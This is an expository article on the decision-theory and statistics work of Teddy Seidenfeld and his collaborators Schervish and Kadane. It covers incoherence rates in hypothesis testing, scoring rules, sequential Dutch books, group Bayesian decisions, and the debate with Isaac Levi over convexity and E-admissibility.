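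For an agent who maximizes expected utility, this problem affects what the agent believes but not what to do. Under other decision rules, the choice itself can depend on the currency. Suppose option A loses $0.50 in state 1 and $2 in state 2, while option B loses $1 in both. The minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst loss, picks B. In euros, A loses €1 in both states, while B loses €2 in state 1 and €0.50 in state 2, so minimax picks A. B has the lower expected loss in either currency, at $1 against $1.25 with the first probabilities and €0.80 against €1 with the second.

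One way to recover the agent's beliefs, discussed by Baccelli (2017), is to ask about hypothetical preferences. If the agent would still be indifferent between the two dollar tickets on learning that the states were equally likely, then dollars are the constant prize and 1/2 is the right probability. But nobody can read that answer from the bets the agent actually makes, so this approach gives up the main attraction of defining belief by betting behavior.

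### Degrees of incoherence

De Finetti's test for coherence gives only a yes or a no. The buyer from the first section who paid $6 each for a $10 ticket on rain and a $10 ticket on dry weather was sure to lose $2. Someone who pays $5.01 for each is also incoherent, but loses only 2 cents. The loss alone is a poor measure of incoherence, though, because an opponent can double it by doubling the bets.

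In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divide the sure loss by the amount that either party invests in the bets. If a party's investment is the sum of the most it can lose on each ticket, the buyer who pays $6 per ticket invests $12 and loses $2, which is one sixth of the investment. The seller invests $4 per ticket, or $8, and gains $2, which is a quarter of the investment.

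In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (2002), first presented in 2000, they then applied a rate of this kind to the very common practice of fixing the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis at 0.05, whatever the sample size. Suppose a scientist averages n measurements, each with a normal error of standard deviation 1, to test whether a quantity is 0 (the null hypothesis) or 1 (the alternative). A scientist who follows this practice rejects the null if the average is above 1.645/√n.

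A Bayesian who thinks the two possible errors equally bad would reject the null when the evidence outweighs the prior odds in its favor. For an average of m, the likelihood ratio in favor of the alternative is exp(n(m − 1/2)). Setting m equal to the scientist's cut-off gives the prior odds on the null that would justify the same test:

exp(1.645√n − n/2).

The implied prior probability of the null is about 0.61 with 9 measurements, about 0.014 with 25, and about 1 in 370 trillion with 100. Planning to take more measurements doesn't make the null hypothesis less plausible, so no single prior fits the practice. *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk* (Malinsky 2015) explains how Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish turn this into bets. Preferring the 0.05 test to another test means preferring one pair of error risks to another, and the difference between the two pairs has the form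 of a bet on the null. Combining such bets at different sample sizes can produce a sure loss.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish expected a high rate of incoherence, or were at least surprised by the answer, which Seidenfeld summed up as "Not very incoherent!" The rate is low for large samples because, with 25 or more measurements, all the implied probabilities are below about 0.014, so the prices can't differ by more than 1.4 cents on the dollar. They can differ more for small samples.

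Seidenfeld thinks the implied prior is the better objection. With 100 measurements, a cut-off of 1/2 would reduce the probability of either error to less than one in a million. Someone who still accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a true null must already be practically certain that the null is false, in which case "why bother even to test?"

Malinsky doubts that the betting result should persuade a scientist who isn't already a Bayesian. The sure loss requires multiplying the trades by suitable numbers, and it is unclear what those numbers would mean in a laboratory. A scientist can't run a test 2.7 times, and repeating a test on the same data achieves nothing. He adds that the trio never claimed to be trying to convert such scientists. But he finds another criticism in their work, one using only the scientist's own terms, that fixed-level testing can have higher error risks than necessary when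 several tests are averaged.

The example above shows this too. Suppose a laboratory runs half its tests with 9 measurements and half with 25. At the 0.05 level, it rejects 5% of true nulls and misses an average of 4.4% of true alternatives. If it used a cut-off of 1/2 in every test, both figures would be about 3.7%. A scientist could reply that each test has to meet the 5% standard separately, since the cut-off of 1/2 rejects 6.7% of true nulls in the smaller samples. But the scientist would then have to explain why the separate standard is worth more errors of both kinds overall, so the objection no longer depends on anyone's willingness to bet.

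### Scoring rules and finitely additive mixtures

De Finetti worried that people might set their prices for bets by guessing what the opponent would do, so his second test of coherence has no opponent. A forecaster announces probabilities and gets a penalty for each one, equal to the square of its difference from 1 if the event happens, or from 0 if it doesn't. This is the Brier score. Forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather get a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.50 either way, so they dominate the first pair. De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts can be dominated exactly when the same numbers, used as prices, allow a sure loss.

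The Brier score, like many others, is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by announcing their actual credences. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pruss credits Predd and colleagues with extending the domination result in 2009 to continuous, strictly proper scores that add up over events, when the number of possible states is finite. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (2009), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane studied what happens when a score is discontinuous.

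For example, one can add a penalty of 1 to the Brier score for every forecast on the wrong side of 1/2. The score is still strictly proper if a forecast of exactly 1/2 for rain counts as predicting rain, and a forecast of exactly 1/2 for dry weather counts as predicting that it won't stay dry.

| Forecasts (rain, dry) | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
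| 0.55, 0.55 | 1.505 | 1.505 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.49, 0.51 | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| Toss a fair coin between the last two | 1.51 | 1.49 |

Both forecasts in a coherent pair predict the same weather, so if they are wrong, the pair gets the extra penalty twice and scores at least 2.5. No coherent pair can therefore dominate 0.6 and 0.6. The pair 0.55 and 0.55 dominates it but is also incoherent. Tossing a coin to choose between two coherent pairs can also dominate it. More generally, Schervish and colleagues proved that if forecasters may randomize, every incoherent set of forecasts has an alternative that dominates it, as long as the scores are strictly proper and bounded below and do not jump as a forecast approaches the truth.

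The coin toss in the table can be improved slightly. Replacing 0.49 and 0.51 with 0.499 and 0.501 brings the penalties closer to 1.5 in both kinds of weather, and 0.4999 and 0.5001 bring them closer still. No ordinary mixture of this kind reaches exactly 1.5, but a finitely additive one does. The forecaster picks n from a uniform distribution on the integers from 2 up, and forecasts 1/2 − 1/n for rain and 1/2 + 1/n for dry weather. Each n has probability 0, so the expected penalties are exactly 2.5 and 0.5. A fair coin toss between this and the pair 0.5 and 0.5 gives exactly 1.5 in both kinds of weather, the lowest expected penalty possible for someone whose credence in rain is 1/2.

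In a 2020 paper with Stern, the trio extended the idea from forecasting to every decision problem with losses bounded below. If an option does not maximize expected utility under any prior, some finitely additive mixed strategy does better by at least a fixed amount in every state. This result gave them general versions of a minimax theorem and a complete class theorem, both in the tradition of the statistician Abraham Wald. The complete class theorem relates the options worth considering to those that are best under some prior. Seidenfeld told Augustin and colleagues that the result came as a complete surprise while he and his coauthors were working on scoring rules.

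This is a strong theoretical argument for finite additivity, but it is less useful as advice. No physical device can draw an integer from the uniform distribution, and whatever integer someone did draw, a larger one could give a better forecast. The distribution that fills the gap in the table also causes the non-conglomerability in the coin case, so anyone who accepts the distribution here must accept that consequence too.

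### The 1999 book

In 1999, Cambridge University Press published *Rethinking the Foundations of Statistics*, an early selection of the trio's papers. The first part is about cooperative decisions. The second, "The Truth About Consequences", contains "State-dependent Utilities" and two papers on finite additivity, one on its conflict with avoiding a sure loss and one on its implications for statistics. The third is about non-cooperative decisions and learning from shared evidence. The chapter "Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities" applies the problem of the two currencies to the question of whether two Bayesians who disagree can act as one, which the three had begun to study after Seidenfeld returned to Pittsburgh.

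## Group and sequential decisions, and the disagreement with Levi

At Washington University, Seidenfeld and Edward McClennen argued about sequential decisions, in which a person makes one choice now and expects to make another later. Seidenfeld told Augustin and colleagues that they debated the role of conditional probabilities in these problems and never found enough common ground to agree. The dispute reached print in Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), which compared two ways of weakening expected utility theory.

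Ordering requires that, given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that these rankings are transitive. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson defines independence as requiring that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, if Z has the same probability in both. Many economists wanted to drop independence because people commonly violate it in puzzles devised by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

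For example, suppose an urn like Ellsberg's holds ten balls, each red or black, with at least three of each color. A red ticket pays $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and a black ticket pays $10 if it is black. The probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, so a cautious agent, who values every option at its lowest expected payoff, values each ticket at $3. If a fair coin decides which ticket the agent gets, the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the urn holds, so the agent values the coin toss at $5.

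This agent satisfies ordering, because it assigns every option a single number. But it violates independence. It prefers $3.10 in cash to a red ticket, yet it values an even chance of a red or a black ticket at $5 and an even chance of $3.10 or a black ticket at $3.05.

### The 1988 argument

Suppose someone sells the agent the coin toss for $4.50. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the tickets and values it at $3. The seller offers $3.10 for it, and the agent accepts. The agent has lost $1.40, whatever the outcomes of the coin toss and the urn. In *Decisions Without Ordering* (1990), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane argue that agents need independence to avoid a sequential Dutch book of this kind, a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

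A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and considers only plans that it will actually carry out. It would refuse to buy the toss if it expected to sell the ticket. Seidenfeld's argument applies to this agent too. With the urn, it goes like this:

1. The agent can take $4 now or toss the coin. After heads it may accept or refuse a red ticket, and after tails it may accept or refuse a black one. It would accept either, so the toss is worth $5 and the agent tosses.
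2. Now replace each ticket with $3 in cash. After the toss, the agent would regard the cash as exactly as good as the ticket.
3. The toss is now worth only $3, so the agent takes the $4.

The replacement reverses the first choice, although the agent will be indifferent between each ticket and the cash when the time comes. This agent violates a principle that Rabinowicz (1995) calls dynamic substitution, which requires a plan to remain acceptable if one option in it is replaced by an equally good one at a later choice.

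Seidenfeld thought that Levi's way of dropping ordering avoids this problem. Under every probability in the range, the expected value of a red ticket is between $3 and $7, so an agent who uses E-admissibility may choose either the ticket or $4 in cash. The agent isn't indifferent between them, because adding a cent to the cash wouldn't make the agent prefer the cash. The agent is indifferent only between options that have the same expected utility under every function in the agent's set. Swapping one such option for another leaves the expected utility of the whole plan unchanged under every function, so it can't affect the first choice. Independence also holds, because mixing two options with the same third option never changes which one has the higher expected utility under a given function.

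However, Levi's rule doesn't by itself prevent the loss of $1.40. Buying the toss for $4.50 has an expected profit of $0.50 under every function, and selling either ticket for $3.10 is permissible afterwards. An agent following Levi's rule could therefore make both trades but could also keep the ticket, whereas the cautious agent has to sell it.

### Replies and a rejoinder

McClennen and Peter Hammond both commented on the paper. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, McClennen preferred to give up independence, while Hammond opposed any weakening of the standard theory.

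McClennen's theory of resolute choice allows an agent to adopt the best plan at the outset and carry it out because it is the plan. A resolute agent who bought the coin toss would keep either ticket and refuse the $3.10. This prevents the loss, but the agent has to turn down $3.10 for a ticket that it would now value at $3 if it considered only its possible future outcomes. McClennen and those who judge each choice only by what could still happen disagree mainly about whether a past plan can be a reason to do that.

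Under Hammond's consequentialist principle, what an agent may end up with should depend only on the consequences available, not on how a decision tree spreads the choices over time. Hammond used this principle to defend both axioms, so he had as much reason to object to Levi's theory as to McClennen's.

An opponent of independence might also complain that dynamic substitution assumes what Seidenfeld wanted to prove. Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, says that Seidenfeld tried to answer this complaint with a separate proof of the principle in his *Rejoinder* (1988) to the two comments. After Rabinowicz challenged him, Seidenfeld gave another argument, which assumes that preferences are stable over time. The urn example can illustrate this argument too. Suppose the agent will choose between a red ticket and $3 after heads, and between a black ticket and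 $3 after tails. The agent will be indifferent each time, so always taking the ticket and always taking the cash both seem acceptable plans. But at the start, the agent strictly prefers the plan of taking the ticket, which it values at $5, to the plan of taking the cash, which it values at $3.

Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, thinks the crux is how to model future choices between branches when the agent will be indifferent between them. She finds the argument much more persuasive than its critics supposed, though she also considers ways to resist it. One natural response is that an agent could break later ties in favor of its original plan without losing anything at the time. But this works only for exact ties. If the cash is $3.01, the agent will take it unless it is resolute in McClennen's sense.

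### Two Bayesians in partnership

Groups provide another reason to give up ordering, since a group may lack a complete ranking even if every member has one. In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish considered two standard Bayesian agents who form a partnership. They required the partnership to satisfy the Pareto condition, which means it strictly prefers one option to another whenever both partners do. They proved that if the partners differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the partnership can't be a standard Bayesian agent unless one partner makes all the decisions.

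Suppose Ana and Ben both value the best prize at 1 and the worst at 0. Ana gives event E a probability of 0.2 and values a middle prize at 0.8. Ben gives E a probability of 0.8 and values the middle prize at 0.2. A gamble that pays the middle prize if E happens, and the worst prize otherwise, is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to both of them. They would both prefer a 0.2 chance of the best prize and a 0.8 chance of the worst, which is worth 0.2. But an agent who averages their opinions gives E a probability of 0.5 and the middle prize a value of 0.5. This agent values the first gamble at 0.25 and so prefers it to the second, even though Ana and Ben both prefer the second.

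No other compromise works for Ana and Ben. Let p be the partnership's probability for E, and v its value for the middle prize. Both partners prefer any chance of the best prize above 0.16 to the gamble, and prefer the gamble to any chance below 0.16. The partnership must therefore value the gamble at exactly 0.16, so

pv = 0.16.

Now consider a coin toss. After heads, it pays the best prize if E happens and the worst prize otherwise. After tails, it pays the middle prize. Ana and Ben both value this at 0.5, so the partnership must too, and

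(p + v) / 2 = 0.5.

The only solutions are p = 0.2 with v = 0.8, which are Ana's opinions, and p = 0.8 with v = 0.2, which are Ben's.

If Ana and Ben disagreed only about probabilities or only about values, they could compromise by averaging their probabilities or values. The difficulty comes from disagreeing about both. In *Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities*, Seidenfeld and his two coauthors found that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if the value of a prize can depend on the state.

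### The quarrel over convexity

Levi's theory replaced the single probability and the single utility with a set of each. He required both sets to be convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members, and he combined every probability in one set with every utility in the other. For Ana and Ben, his theory would include every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and every value of the middle prize in the same range. If both are 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.25, so Levi's partnership could choose it over a 0.2 chance of the best prize, even though both partners prefer the 0.2 chance. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish would represent the partnership by just two probability-utility pairs, Ana's and Ben's.

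Levi kept convexity and rejected an unrestricted Pareto condition. He defended his position in an after-dinner talk at the 2005 symposium in Pittsburgh. Seidenfeld quotes the talk at length in his memorial presentation, *Isaac Levi* (2019). Levi argued that someone whose values conflict should not rule out any potential resolution of the conflict in advance. He counted the averages among these resolutions, so he wanted to keep them permissible. He also insisted on keeping judgments of probability separate from judgments of value.

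The example of Ana and Ben gives Levi some support, because they reject the gamble for different reasons. Ana thinks E is unlikely, and Ben doesn't much like the prize. If Ben is right about E and Ana is right about the prize, the gamble is worth 0.64. Their agreement could disappear if one of them persuaded the other, so it is a weak reason to rule the gamble out. But if neither persuades the other and they still have to act, it is hard to explain to them why their partnership may do something they both oppose.

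Levi couldn't easily treat this as a problem only for groups, because he wanted one model of rationality for every kind of agent. His critics had a similar aim, and Carnegie Mellon University describes their project as relaxing Bayesian norms so that the same standard can apply to individuals and cooperative groups.

Convexity is also a problem when only probabilities are in doubt. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, recall that Seidenfeld often challenges convexity with an example involving independence. A simple case is a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with independent tosses either way. The average of the two probability functions gives each toss a 0.5 probability of heads, but gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34, when independence would require 0.25. So if an agent's set contains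 both functions, and the tosses are independent under every function in it, the set can't be convex.

### From pairs to menus

In "A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences" (1995), the trio gave axioms for an agent who strictly prefers one option to another whenever every member of some set of standard Bayesians does. The options are "horse lotteries", which work like bets on a horse race with lottery tickets as prizes. The set of Bayesians need not be convex and can consist of separate pieces, as it does for Ana and Ben.

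But these preferences don't always reveal which set an agent has. Suppose an agent's set contains only two probabilities for E, 0.25 and 0.75. The agent strictly prefers one bet to another if its expected value is higher at both probabilities. Expected value is linear in the probability, so the bet is also better at every probability in between. An agent whose set contains the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore has the same preferences between pairs of bets.

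Choices from larger menus can reveal more. The agent with the whole range may choose a sure 0.4 over a bet that pays 1 if E happens, because the 0.4 is better if the probability of E is below 0.4. The agent may also choose the 0.4 over a bet that pays 1 if E doesn't happen, because the 0.4 is better if the probability of E is above 0.6. But when all three options are available, one of the bets is always worth at least 0.5, so no probability makes the 0.4 the best choice.

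In a 2003 paper, Seidenfeld and his co-authors compared three rules for choosing with sets of probabilities, which give different results here. Maximality, associated with Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expectation under every probability function in the set.

| Rule | Permissible choices from the three |
|---|---|
| Highest minimum expectation | Sure 0.4 |
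| Maximality | Sure 0.4, bet on E, bet against E |
| E-admissibility | Bet on E, bet against E |

Levi had known since 1974 that pairwise comparisons can't reproduce his rule. The example also shows why Hammond's principle conflicts with the rule. Suppose the agent first decides whether to take the bet against E and, if it declines, chooses between the bet on E and the sure 0.4. It could end up with the 0.4, which the rule doesn't allow it to choose when all three options are available at once.

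Randomizing removes this problem. A fair coin toss between the two bets is worth 0.5 under every probability, so the toss beats the sure 0.4 in a direct comparison. Walley proved that pairwise comparisons are enough if the menu includes all such mixtures and the set of probabilities is convex and closed (it includes its boundary). The 2003 paper, which Levi co-wrote, extended this result but also found exceptions when the set isn't closed. For three states, one can draw a set of probabilities as a region in a triangle. If the region is shaped like a running track, removing one point where a straight side meets a curve leaves it convex, and every line that touched its edge still touches it. Removing the point therefore doesn't change the results of pairwise comparisons, but it can change which options are E-admissible.

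In "Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty" (2007), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane went further, with a result that took them nearly twenty years to see. They showed that, when there are finitely many states and the utility is fixed, E-admissibility can distinguish any two sets of probabilities, convex or not.

A simple menu makes the result plausible. To test whether a probability function q belongs to an agent's set, the menu lets the agent bet on or against each state, at prices that are fair under q, or do nothing. Under any other probability function, at least one bet has a positive expected profit, so doing nothing is best only under q and is E-admissible exactly when q is in the set. For example, if bets on and against E each cost 0.5 and pay 1, doing nothing is permissible for the agent with the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75, but not for the agent with just the two endpoints.

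So requiring convexity excludes some patterns of choice, and Levi needed a reason to call them irrational. These patterns may be hard to observe, though, because watching an agent choose a bet doesn't show whether the agent also considered it permissible to do nothing.

### Later work

Several chapters of the 2022 volume extend or limit these results. Enrique Miranda and Arthur Van Camp drop the Archimedean condition, which roughly says that no difference in value is infinitely greater than another. According to Augustin and colleagues, choice functions then generally lose some of the main properties of the trio's representation, though important special cases keep valuable ones. Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Augustin propose measuring the stability of an option's E-admissibility by examining the probabilities that support it. In the example above, the bet on E is a best choice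 for every probability from 0.5 to 0.75, which is half the range.

De Bock and de Cooman began their theory of sets of desirable option sets at Seidenfeld's insistence, after he had long argued that pairwise comparisons are not powerful enough. An option set is desirable if the agent judges that at least one option in it is worth having, even if the agent can't say which. Suppose bets on and against E each cost 0.4 and pay 1. The pair is desirable because at least one of the bets is favorable whatever the probability of E, although neither bet is favorable under every probability. De Bock and de Cooman use the theory to study the kind of independence in Seidenfeld's example and its relation to E-admissibility.

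The trio's earlier work on pairwise preferences also remains in use. In *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-Like Belief Change*, Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025) build on a framework that unifies that work with Walley's and covers quantum as well as classical probabilities. They find that when an agent in this framework learns from evidence, two of the standard axioms for revising beliefs can fail, even if the evidence is consistent with what the agent already believed. They attribute the failures to a possible loss of precision, which they connect with dilation.

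In the 2005 talk, Levi said that the ability of his rule, E-admissibility, to distinguish convex from non-convex sets couldn't undermine the convexity requirement. This is a fair logical point, since a rule can describe an opinion without making it rational. Both sides also claimed to want as few restrictions on rational opinion as possible, which for Levi meant keeping every compromise permissible and for his critics meant not forcing anyone to include the compromises. Levi ended by predicting that his "good friends and colleagues and most profound critics" would continue to disagree.

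Seidenfeld says that more than thirty years of friendly debate with Levi left their disagreement unresolved. In his 2018 message for the volume in Seidenfeld's honor, Levi again allowed for disagreement. He also remarked that it was hard to believe, in a world of "Alternative Facts and Fake News", that people like Seidenfeld had spent their lives discussing truth and uncertainty.
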